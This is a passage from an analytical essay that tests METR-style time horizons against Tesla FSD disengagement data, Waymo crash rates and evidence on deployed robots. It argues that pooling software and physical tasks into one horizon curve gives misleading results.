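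Even without version 14.1, the horizon quadrupled from version 13.2 to version 14.3, within about 18 months. At METR's rate, that would have taken more than three years.

Roth fits a trend to six data points for all roads, which rise from 128 miles per critical disengagement in 2022 to 1,950 in June 2026, and finds that the distance doubles every 0.97 years. The fit places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, but Fortune (2025) dates its release to May 2025. With the later date, the distance tripled between early 2022 and May 2025, doubling about every two years, and then grew fivefold in 13 months.

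The share of drives without a critical disengagement followed a similar course. It was 95.2% in March 2023, dipped to 82%, and was back at 95.0% in September 2025. It then jumped to 99.2% in December 2025 and was 98.2% in May 2026. A doubling time isn't meaningful for a plateau followed by a jump.

The jump from version 13 to version 14 is probably real, since 12 of the 17 volunteers with usable records on both did as well or better on version 14. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because it leaves out everyone who had no critical disengagement on version 14.

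Forecasts are much less certain. Roth estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers at around 30,000 city miles between disengagements, and projects that Tesla will reach the equivalent level around 2031. At METR's rate, Tesla would reach it around 2034. Roth's 90% interval for the trend spans a factor of about 100 by 2032.

### Who decides that the car has failed

A disengagement is the driver's decision. The FSD Community Tracker, the website that METR used, classifies a disengagement as critical if the driver acts to prevent an accident, running a red light or some other unsafe action. A disengagement because the car is in the wrong lane or is being discourteous to other drivers is non-critical. Tapping the accelerator lightly to get a hesitant car moving counts only as an intervention. Fortune reports that volunteers record these events on the car's screen during the drive and that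 the most active volunteers receive weekly recognition.

The horizon depends heavily on which disengagements are counted. For version 12.3.6, Electrek reported 28 miles between all disengagements and 181 miles between critical ones. At 40 mph, the average speed for equal city and highway miles, the horizon is 29 minutes if all disengagements count and 3.1 hours if only critical ones do. That difference equals about four and a half years of progress at METR's rate. METR does not distinguish the two kinds in its description of its data.

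The rates of critical disengagements and of all disengagements can move in opposite directions. Between versions 13.2 and 14.3, the share of drives with a critical disengagement fell from 3.5% to 1.0%, while the share with any disengagement rose from 20% to 36%. Roth attributes the rise to one faulty build, 14.3.2, which braked for no reason and made navigation errors. That build also introduced a structured way to log the reasons for disengagements, which may also have led drivers to record more disengagements.

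A nervous driver takes over where a relaxed one would wait, and an inattentive driver may miss a real danger. Drivers' trust in the system also changes over time. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, cites falling disengagement rates as evidence both that FSD has become more reliable and that drivers have become more comfortable with it. If greater comfort explains part of the fall, the time horizon has grown more than the car's driving has improved.

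Drivers also choose when to use the system, a bias that METR acknowledged. In North America in 2025, highways made up 63% of the miles that Teslas drove with FSD, but only 46% of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Small local streets made up 4% and 11%, respectively. Tesla cannot adjust its fleet-wide figures for traffic, weather or time of day.

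Adjusting for road type alone makes a large difference to Tesla's safety claims. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the company's figure of 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD, about seven times the US average of 700,000. But people driving Teslas with active safety features went about 2 million miles per major collision, according to the filing, so FSD's advantage over similar cars is about 2.5-fold. FSD's collision rates on each type of road imply that it would go about 3.8 million miles per major collision on the same mix of roads as those cars, which reduces the advantage to 1.9-fold. The FSD figures reflect the combined performance of the system and its human supervisor.

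The small sample is a lesser problem. Electrek counted 40,000 miles of volunteer data for version 13.2.9, and Fortune reported one critical disengagement about every 340 miles. That makes roughly 120 events, which would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the drives were a random sample, but they are not. Published figures from the same tracker also differ. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) gave 40 city miles per critical intervention for the latest software, whereas Roth's city figure for version 13.2 is 217. The first figure implies a horizon of 55 minutes, and the second implies five hours.

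### Exposure time and task length

Most driving is easy, but on rare occasions a driver has about a second to react, as when a child runs out from behind a van. Twenty hours of driving contain more of these moments than one hour does, but the moments are no harder. In a twenty-hour software project, by contrast, later work builds on earlier decisions, so an early mistake can ruin all the work that depends on it.

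A driver can also hand over the wheel at any rest stop to someone who knows little more than the destination. Under METR's rule for work that divides this easily, a long drive is more like a short task repeated many times than one long task.

The 20-hour horizon is an extrapolation from drives about one fortieth as long. With version 14.3, about 1% of drives included a critical disengagement, and one occurred every 1,750 miles on all roads, so the average drive was about 17 miles and took roughly half an hour.

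The method also doesn't test whether longer drives are harder, because it assumes a constant failure rate, which fixes the relation between time and success in advance. Going from half the horizon to the full horizon lowers the log-odds of success by 0.88 regardless of the data. A proper test would compare the first hour of a drive with the fourth on the same kind of road. Comparing short trips with long ones could give the opposite result, because long trips use highways more.

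Where someone drives can matter more than how long they drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so an hour at the same speed is 3.6 times as risky for them in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have rates of 0.70 and 0.57, so the two cities are almost equally difficult for them. Los Angeles is much safer than San Francisco for human drivers, at 2.42, but Waymo's rate there is higher, at 0.91. Differences in how often people report crashes may explain part of this, but human driving time could not explain any of it.

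Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison doesn't fully account for driving conditions. Waymo notes that crashes are more frequent late at night and that none of the cities in its data gets much snow.

### Crash rates in the same units

A 50% success rate is far too low a standard for driving, because a passenger can't undo a crash the way a programmer can discard a software agent's failed attempt and run it again. Converting crash rates into time horizons shows how much too low that standard is.

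By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. By June they were adding more than 4 million a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). Waymo's human comparison rates exclude freeways, so METR's city speed of 30 mph is a reasonable basis for the conversion:

| Driver and event | Average miles between events | 50% horizon | Chance in a half-hour trip |
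|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD 14.3, critical disengagement in a city | 853 | 20 hours | 1 in 57 |
| Human, crash with any injury | 256,000 | 5,900 hours | 1 in 17,000 |
| Waymo, crash with any injury | 1.4 million | 33,000 hours | 1 in 94,000 |
| Human, crash with an airbag deployment | 600,000 | 14,000 hours | 1 in 40,000 |
| Waymo, crash with an airbag deployment | 3.3 million | 77,000 hours | 1 in 220,000 |
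| Human, crash with a serious injury or death | 4.3 million | 100,000 hours | 1 in 290,000 |
| Waymo, crash with a serious injury or death | 74 million | 1.7 million hours | 1 in 4.9 million |

The last row rests on only about three crashes, so it is very imprecise.

A person who drives an hour a day would take 16 years to cover the human horizon for injury crashes. Waymo's fleet drives that many hours in less than half a day. At that scale, even very rare failures happen regularly, and the useful measure is the chance of a crash on each trip. Human drivers complete about 99.994% of half-hour trips without an injury crash, and Waymo's cars complete about 99.999%.

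The Tesla row is not directly comparable with the others, because a critical disengagement is a driver's judgment that something unsafe was about to happen, not an actual crash. Human drivers go about 300 times as far between injury crashes as FSD goes between critical disengagements. If one in 300 of those disengagements would have led to an injury crash without the driver, unsupervised FSD would be about as safe as a person, but if one in ten would have, it would be 30 times as dangerous. Nobody can observe that share directly, because the driver has already stepped in. Roth calculates about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash with FSD, but those crashes happened under supervision, so the ratio can't be used to estimate that share either.

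Waymo's crash figures leave out cases where a car stops in the middle of the road or needs human help without hitting anything. They also include collisions that other drivers caused. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR found it unclear how to interpret this.

The comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, though peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would shrink from 5.5-fold to 3.7-fold. The airbag comparison shows a 5.6-fold advantage without any correction for underreporting.

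The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind drivers would normally report to the police, or about a third as many as human drivers. IIHS had to judge which of Waymo's crashes met that standard, and it included crashes without injuries. The result supports Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, though the margin is smaller than the one Waymo reports.

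This gap between a car that usually drives safely and one that can be trusted to drive without human supervision helps explain why self-driving cars took so long to arrive. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license. Understanding AI reports that, a decade later, Waymo operates in 11 cities and unusual situations are still perhaps the biggest obstacle to its expansion.

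### What human time adds

METR notes that mean time between failures is already a valid measure for driving. It needs no assumed slope and no list of tasks, and anyone who records miles and failures consistently can follow its trend.

Waymo's crash record shows that driving progress can be measured without disengagements. In its first 71.1 million driverless miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed. In the next 149.5 million, it had about 32. If Waymo counted both periods the same way, its crash rate fell by more than half, while the human rate used for comparison barely changed. This trend doesn't depend on when a supervising driver decides to take over, although new cities and routes could still affect it.

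Restating such a trend in human time doesn't change its doubling time, because converting miles to hours at a fixed speed multiplies every value by the same number, as does multiplying by ln 2. The conversion changes only the level of the horizon and the relative weight of city and highway driving, since a city mile takes twice as long as a highway mile.

Measuring tasks by human time lets METR put driving on the same chart as software. METR still points readers to that comparison and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. But systems with equal horizons aren't necessarily equally useful. FSD 14.3's horizon is about 20 hours, close to the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. At that horizon, the language model completes a project of about two working days half the time, which is useful if someone can check the result.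 FSD gets through 40 half-hour city trips in a row half the time without the driver having to prevent something unsafe, so it still needs a driver.

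## Robots at work: what separates deployed tasks from undeployed ones

Business use tests a robot harder than a filmed demonstration does, because failures cost money. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how close robots had come to being reliable enough for such use on 14 tasks from industry, households and navigation. They judged each task by the best available robot, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a script or are teleoperated, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

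### Fourteen tasks and five stages

The survey sorts the tasks into five stages. In the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of a task. In the "significant limits in lab" stage, they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and in the "validated in lab" stage, they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. In the pilot stage, they do real work in a limited area or role, and in production, they do commercial work of proven value.

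Two of the February ratings are already out of date. Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding as "validated in lab" because no robot was folding the full range of basic clothing commercially. Two weeks later, Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by the robot maker Weave, whose machines fold customers' mixed laundry in a San Francisco laundromat with help from remote staff. They gave package handling the same rating because their survey found no deployment. By late summer, Understanding AI listed turning packages the right way round as one of four kinds of work that make up much of what deployed humanoids do. Both tasks now meet the survey's definition of a pilot.

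The survey gives no human times, so most of those below are rough guesses, though the warehouse time is measured. The key estimate is the 66 seconds that Physical Intelligence's robot took, divided by five because the survey lists the robot as five times slower than a person.

| Task | Human time | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Move a package between conveyor belts | 3 seconds (estimate) | Pilot (February: validated in lab) |
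| Insert an unfamiliar key or similar object | 13 seconds (estimate) | Significant limits in lab |
| Pick or stow a warehouse item | 15 seconds (measured) | Production |
| Fold one garment | 30 seconds (estimate) | Pilot (February: validated in lab) |
| Take out the trash | 3 minutes (estimate) | Significant limits in lab |
| Water houseplants | 5 minutes (estimate) | Significant limits in lab |
| Connect three cables inside a PC | 5 minutes (estimate) | Significant limits in lab |
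| Tidy a bedroom and make the bed | 10 minutes (estimate) | Validated in lab |
| Take a person through a large building | 10 minutes (estimate) | Pilot |
| Deliver food 500 meters or more | 15 minutes (estimate) | Pilot |
| Cook a simple meal | 20 minutes (estimate) | Early research |
| Clean a kitchen after a meal | 30 minutes (estimate) | Significant limits in lab |
| Assemble a dressing table | 1 hour (estimate) | Early research |
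| Inspect a pipeline or seabed | Up to 2 hours (battery life) | Production |

Across all 14 tasks, the rank correlation between human completion time and deployment stage is only −0.22, where −1 would mean that longer tasks were always at an earlier stage. Without the three navigation tasks it is −0.69, so among tasks that involve handling objects, the longer ones tend to be further from deployment. Furniture assembly fits this pattern. In the best attempt the survey found, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing.

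Halving or doubling one estimate would move that task only a few places. A bigger problem is that the survey's longer tasks also have harder requirements. The furniture robot must assemble a model it has never built, and the robot cook must learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Part of the −0.69 may come from these requirements rather than from length.

The key task and the warehouse task take a person about the same amount of time, but they are three stages apart. Food delivery takes a person far longer than the key task but is two stages ahead of it, the reverse of what human completion time would predict.

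Underwater inspection is a weak example of an inversion, though it seems the most striking. The two hours are the battery life of Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater robot. It works at depths of up to 300 meters, where ordinary divers cannot go, so there is no natural human time to compare it with. A pipeline survey also divides into short stretches, like a long drive, so under METR's rule it is closer to a short task done many times.

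### Picking up unfamiliar objects

Whether robots can grasp unfamiliar objects now depends on the setting. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain report that warehouse robots pick thousands of kinds of objects with over 99% reliability, possibly 99.9%. Amazon has published lower figures for single attempts and much more detail about failures.

In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of thousands of picks from working Amazon robots. The robots use suction cups to lift items out of jumbled piles that can contain any product in the warehouse. About 11 attempts succeeded for every one that failed, a success rate of 92%. If a robot can try again and the attempts are independent, it succeeds within two tries 99.3% of the time, which may explain the "over 99%" figure.

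Attempts on the same item are probably not independent. Wang and colleagues list products that are hard to lift because of properties that don't change between attempts, including heavy boxes, floppy plastic bags, transparent containers and round bottles. Their system also scores the possible grips and favors those most likely to work, so the success rate describes picks the system selected.

Stowing is the reverse job. A robot has to push an item into a fabric compartment that is already crowded, behind elastic bands that keep the contents from falling out. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, recorded the outcome of 100,000 attempts in an Amazon warehouse that holds more than a million different products:

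| Outcome | Into free space | After pushing other items aside | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Item still in the gripper, can try again | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Item dropped, damaged or badly placed | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Even if the robot kept retrying whenever it still held the item, until the attempt either succeeded or went wrong, about 5% of items would end in the last row. But only 0.24% of attempts damaged anything. The roboticists' 99% figure may refer to damage, to other machines, or to later versions of this robot.

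The robot's successful stows took an average of 10.9 seconds when there was free space and 13.7 seconds when it had to make room first. Its success rate fell from 91% in the first case to 67% in the second. If a person's time rose by the same proportion as the robot's, a slope of 0.6 would predict a fall only to 89%. Pushing against unseen or flexible objects is much harder for the robot than one would expect from the extra three seconds.

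Human time also includes difficulties that the robot doesn't have. People on the same floor stowed 243 items an hour, against the robots' 224, but they slowed down for large items, low compartments and shelves that needed a stepladder. The robot's arm moves up and down on a frame, so a high shelf adds little time.

Amazon made the job easier in other ways. A person takes each item out of its crate, checks it and sets aside liquids. Conveyors then feed the item into the robot's gripper, so the robot never has to pick anything out of a pile. The software can choose among up to 32 waiting items and 52 compartments. Amazon says its robot Vulcan, which stows items with this kind of gripper, can handle about 75% of the types of item in the company's warehouses and signals a person to deal with the rest.

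Other warehouse robots transfer less well to new objects. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that takes boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse. The company has to train it for about five minutes on every new product. It took about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot says newer ones are twice as fast. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports that a robot foundation model packing bags from a bin into a box sometimes grabbed several at once, dropped one outside the box or left one sticking out.

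### Folding cloth

Cloth changes shape whenever a robot touches it, so even identical shirts rarely start in the same position. Rivière and Denain give Physical Intelligence's success rates as 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's paper on the model, shows that the harder test used a button-up shirt, though jeans were among the 11 kinds of item the model trained on. The robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten, fold and stack it, and 500 seconds for the button-up shirt.

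The success rates differ in the direction that human completion time would predict, since people take longer to fold a button-up shirt. The slope is about 1.8 if the shirt takes twice as long and 0.9 if it takes four times as long. Both values are steeper than in software, but two garments are far too few to establish a slope.

How much slower a robot folds laundry than a person depends heavily on the item. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure fold simple items like towels about five times slower than a person. Physical Intelligence's robot is at least ten times slower with jeans and about twenty times slower with an inside-out T-shirt. If a person folds a towel in 10 seconds and an inside-out T-shirt in 20, the robot would need about 50 seconds for the towel and 400 for the shirt. The shirt would then take the robot eight times as long as the towel,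 though it takes the person only twice as long.

Robots can learn to avoid a particular mistake through practice. In one test, Physical Intelligence laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the robot to fold it wrongly. A fold counted as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 practice attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

Some of the evidence comes from groups that don't sell folding robots. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes how its team trained two robot arms to fold a random T-shirt with 90% success, using about 131 hours of demonstrations. Speeds are also improving. *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (Financial News, September 2026) reported a claim by the company XYZ that it had halved a robot's folding time to about 25 seconds, with 96% success. That could be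 close to human speed, depending on the garment.

Weave's laundromat robot works by itself for 92% of its working time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, the robot depends on a person for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The figure does not measure how often the robot succeeds at its task.

### 850 napkins are 850 tasks

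In 2025 a pair of robot arms run by the startup Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. They worked at 60% of human speed, with a success rate of 99.4%. Each napkin was a separate job, in which the robot took the napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*).

A success rate of 99.4% means that about five of the 850 napkins were folded badly. If the task required every napkin to be right, the robot would complete it only 0.6% of the time. Dyna could call the run a success because a bad fold on one napkin doesn't harm the next. By METR's rule, the task is only as long as folding one napkin, because 850 people could each fold one.

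The time a person needs to fold a napkin is also uncertain. Dyna's robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, an average of 102 seconds each, so a person who is faster by the stated ratio would need 61 seconds. That seems slow for four folds. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a count of more than 700, which would make the implied human time longer. With a slope of 0.6, the success rate implies a horizon of about six hours if a person takes 61 seconds per napkin, and about one hour if a person takes ten seconds. Neither estimate is reliable, because Dyna tested only one short task.

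Counting repetition as length would also reverse the pattern in the survey. If package handling, warehouse work and laundry each counted as an eight-hour shift, the correlation among the 11 object-handling tasks would change from −0.69 to +0.48. Longer tasks would appear closer to deployment only because businesses deploy robots for work that repeats all day.

Repetition can even produce a slope like the one METR finds in software. In *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), a mobile robot stocked supermarket shelves in 70 trials of about ten objects each. It handled more than 98% of the objects correctly but completed only 87% of the trials without an error. Ten objects are 3.3 doublings longer than one, which gives a slope of about 0.6, although the tenth object was no harder than the first. A slope near 0.6 therefore doesn't show that a robot can do work whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

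Long tasks such as rebuilding an engine require more memory than folding napkins, because the mechanic has to know which parts are already back in. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that companies like his should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. According to the article, planning may be hard to separate from the shorter tasks, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan.

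Dyna's endurance still matters commercially. According to SiliconANGLE, many robot models hit errors a few hours into a shift and need a person to fix them. In a later deployment reported by Rivière and Denain, Dyna's robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Heise online reported in February 2026 that Dyna's robots were working in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day.

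### Forgiving tasks, controlled places and new objects

Rivière and Denain explain a task's stage of deployment by whether it tolerates small errors, whether someone controls the surroundings, and how much transfer it requires. Navigation tolerates small errors, since a robot can cross a room ten centimeters off course, but reaching for a glass requires more precision. Warehouses are controlled, while homes aren't designed around robots and are likely to change. A household robot must therefore transfer what it has learned to new objects and layouts, which they call the main bottleneck.

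Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) explains how small errors in manipulation lead to larger ones. When a robot trained on demonstrations places its gripper slightly wrong, it ends up in a situation a little different from its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. When the robot made espresso, for example, it might grasp the filter holder at a bad angle but fail only when it tried to lock the holder into the machine.

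Plugging in cables shows how surroundings affect whether robots can do a task. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. The survey found no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the view is poor. A person needs only seconds per connector for both tasks. But CATL can present the same pack in nearly the same position every time, an advantage that human completion time doesn't reflect.

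The key task shows the effect of requiring a skill to transfer to new objects. An unfamiliar key barely slows a person down. Physical Intelligence's robot has opened a lockbox and a door, but probably after training on those particular locks. No robot has demonstrated the survey's task, which requires using keys the robot hasn't seen.

A task doesn't need all three advantages to be deployed. Amazon's robots can handle a million products because their surroundings are fixed. Underwater robots work in surroundings that nobody controls, but they can drift a little without harm. Watering plants is harder to explain, because some spilling is acceptable, yet in the clearest demonstration a humanoid poured water onto leaves and the floor. The survey's explanation was also developed after looking at the evidence, and the survey doesn't score how forgiving or controlled each task is. A fair test would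 score new tasks before seeing which ones companies deploy.

Easy recovery from failure should be added to their three factors. Amazon's stowing robot loses about 18 to 20 seconds when an item doesn't fit, and it can put the item back and try another. Ultra, a company that packs online orders with Physical Intelligence's model, reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift, and its staff step in remotely when the robot gets stuck. A robot cook can't undo burning the food. The success rate a business needs therefore depends on the consequences of each failure, so a deployed task may have a lower success rate than an undeployed one.

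### Costs, safety and company figures

Deployment also depends on whether a robot is worth buying. Rivière and Denain say that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but can work 20 hours a day. At 20 hours a day, a robot can match the output of one person on an eight-hour shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. Speed matters less in a home, where nobody has to wait for the laundry. A robot that can open only one lock has almost no buyers, even if it opens that lock well.

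A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, according to Understanding AI. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee still has to bring it to the right place.

Safety risks can limit the deployment of a robot that already does its task well. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers. Some fell over after thousands of steps because a circuit board in the leg had gradually flexed until crouching disconnected a cable. Testing the robots on a task that lasts a few minutes would not have revealed that fault.

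Most of the evidence about deployed robots comes from the companies that make or use them. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that nobody has independently reproduced Physical Intelligence's results in homes with its earlier model π0.5. The survey's rating for bedroom tidying relies largely on those results. Even "production" can describe a small operation. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, June 2025) reported that Vulcan had moved from a six-robot pilot to a beta test with 30. Rivière and Denain acknowledge the beta test and support their rating partly with Stretch, which is fully on sale.

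## Putting software and physical tasks on one time scale

The most direct attempt to put software and physical tasks on one scale is a METR study published in July 2025, which expressed progress in many domains as time horizons. METR's horizons for simulated robot arms and Tesla's driving software come from this study. METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many leading models, estimated how long the tasks take people, and mostly used the same kind of curve as in its software study.

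### Five to seven doublings behind

The benchmarks of reading, reasoning and writing gave similar results. On competition mathematics, science questions and programming problems, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks fell in the middle of this group.

Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one to three minutes, but were growing about as fast as the others. That gap is five to seven doublings, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

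OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks in the study, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it sampled. Moving a cursor onto a button takes a little hand-eye coordination and adds perhaps a second to a person's time. METR doubts that clicking explains the whole gap, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at it.

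The human times in the study are rough estimates. Kwa, one of its authors, timed himself on 28 questions from a mathematics benchmark. For programming problems, he estimated 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on his memory of practising for job interviews. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people had completed only 72% of the tasks. Errors like these could easily change a horizon by a factor of two or three, but are unlikely to explain a factor of 40.

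### When to leave a domain out

METR dropped a benchmark if more than half the models had a slope (β) below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, the odds of failure rise 1.28-fold each time human time doubles. A system that completes 95% of ten-second tasks would complete 69% of one-hour tasks if its slope were 0.25, but only about 10% if its slope were 0.6.

Questions about videos failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups were one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14. METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

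Long irrelevant stretches of video might have hidden a real relationship. To check, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the footage needed for each answer. Doubling the length of that footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so there may be no effect.

METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A person can also skip through an hour of video to the relevant moments, so a question about it isn't a one-hour task. The result is evidence against using video length to measure difficulty, but it provides little evidence about human completion time, for which METR found no data on these questions. Completion time can also mislead for physical tasks, because waiting for film to develop or an elevator to arrive adds time without giving the person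 more to do.

The slope of success against task time can be nearly flat even when the times are human completion times. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real jobs. An output succeeded if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task time, or about 0.08 per doubling. In roughly half of the job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

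These tasks have no meaningful horizon under METR's rule. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, but that figure is for a pool of models that includes some from 2023 and 2024. Errors in the workers' time estimates probably flatten the slope somewhat. Still, human time can be a weak guide to difficulty even when no robots are involved.

METR's cut-off identifies benchmarks in which longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. It doesn't detect a domain in which every task is much harder than a software task of the same length, as long as difficulty still rises with length. METR also had no measurements of how difficulty changes with task length for robot arms or driving.

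### Easy for people, hard on a screen

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, tests computer use on 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. One task is to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and old reports while new emails arrive.

The study grouped the tasks by human time and counted a task as hard for AI agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average:

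| Human time | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| More than 2 hours | 76.3% |

Only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for the agents, meaning that the agents earned more than 70% of the credit. One difficulty is a pop-up window that moves around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent uses a screenshot to choose where to click, and the window has moved by the time the agent clicks. Robots that react too slowly to catch a falling cup have the same problem.

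The study concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. Its results support human completion time as a difficulty measure more than that conclusion suggests, since the share of hard tasks rises with each step in length. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. If the tasks under 45 minutes typically take half an hour, the slope is at least 0.4, well above METR's cut-off.

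Time horizons on physical tasks are still far shorter than on software tasks. Assuming a slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% on an updated version of the original two-minute tasks implies a horizon of about 13 minutes, and a success rate of 22% on half-hour tasks implies about 7 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, which is 55 to 100 times as long. These figures come from different models and scoring systems, but I see no sign in them that the 2025 gap had closed.

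### One curve through both kinds of task

Fitting a single curve to software and physical tasks can turn the meaning of a horizon upside down. Take an imaginary system that completes 90% of one-hour software tasks and 20% of ten-second physical tasks. The log-odds of success are ln 9, or 2.20, for the software tasks and ln 0.25, or −1.39, for the physical ones. An hour is 8.49 doublings longer than ten seconds, so

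β = −(2.20 + 1.39) / 8.49 ≈ −0.42

A negative slope means that success rises with task length. The curve crosses 50% at about 97 seconds, and the system succeeds more often than it fails on tasks longer than that. This is the opposite of a normal horizon, beyond which a system fails more often than it succeeds.

Longer tasks could still be harder within each domain, a kind of reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If the slope is 0.6 in both domains, the system has a horizon of 12.7 hours in software and two seconds in physical work. On 97-second tasks, it would complete 99.5% of the software ones and about 3% of the physical ones, so the pooled figure of 50% is far from both rates.

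The pooled horizon also responds perversely to progress. In the table below, the system stays at 90% on one-hour software tasks and improves only on the ten-second physical ones:

| Success on physical tasks | Fitted slope (β) | "Horizon" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.42 | 97 seconds |
| 40% | −0.31 | 25 seconds |
| 90% | 0 | None |
| 95% | 0.09 | More than 3,700 years |

METR's cut-off would reject all four fits. A less obvious problem arises when a benchmark contains software and physical tasks of the same lengths. Suppose a system has a horizon of eight hours in software and one minute in physical work, with a slope of 0.6 in both, and the benchmark has the same mix of tasks at every length. The pooled success rate then reaches 50% at these lengths:

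| Software tasks in the benchmark | Pooled 50% point |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 hours |
| 50% | 22 minutes |
| 20% | 1.8 minutes |

The system is the same in every row, yet the result changes 150-fold. On tasks that take humans 22 minutes, it completes 94% of the software tasks and 6% of the physical ones. With 80% software tasks, the slope near the pooled horizon is still about 0.45, so applying METR's cut-off might not expose the problem. Researchers who added more physical tasks to such a benchmark each year could make progress appear to stop.

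The choice of tasks also matters within a single domain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons grew during 2025. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits horizons to mathematical programming problems and warns that these horizons depend on the human baseline, the type of problem and the mix of attempts available for each model.

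### Chess, where the machine is far ahead

In chess, by contrast, machines can easily do what would take people a long time. Epoch AI describes an estimate by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s would already have had time horizons of hours or days, and that modern ones would have horizons of decades. The estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, which nobody has tested for thinking times as long as ten years.

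Even a much shorter chess horizon would have been a poor guide to other abilities in the 1990s, when robots struggled to pick up chess pieces. It would not have predicted success at other games either. METR notes that machines surpassed people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

### The case for separate horizons

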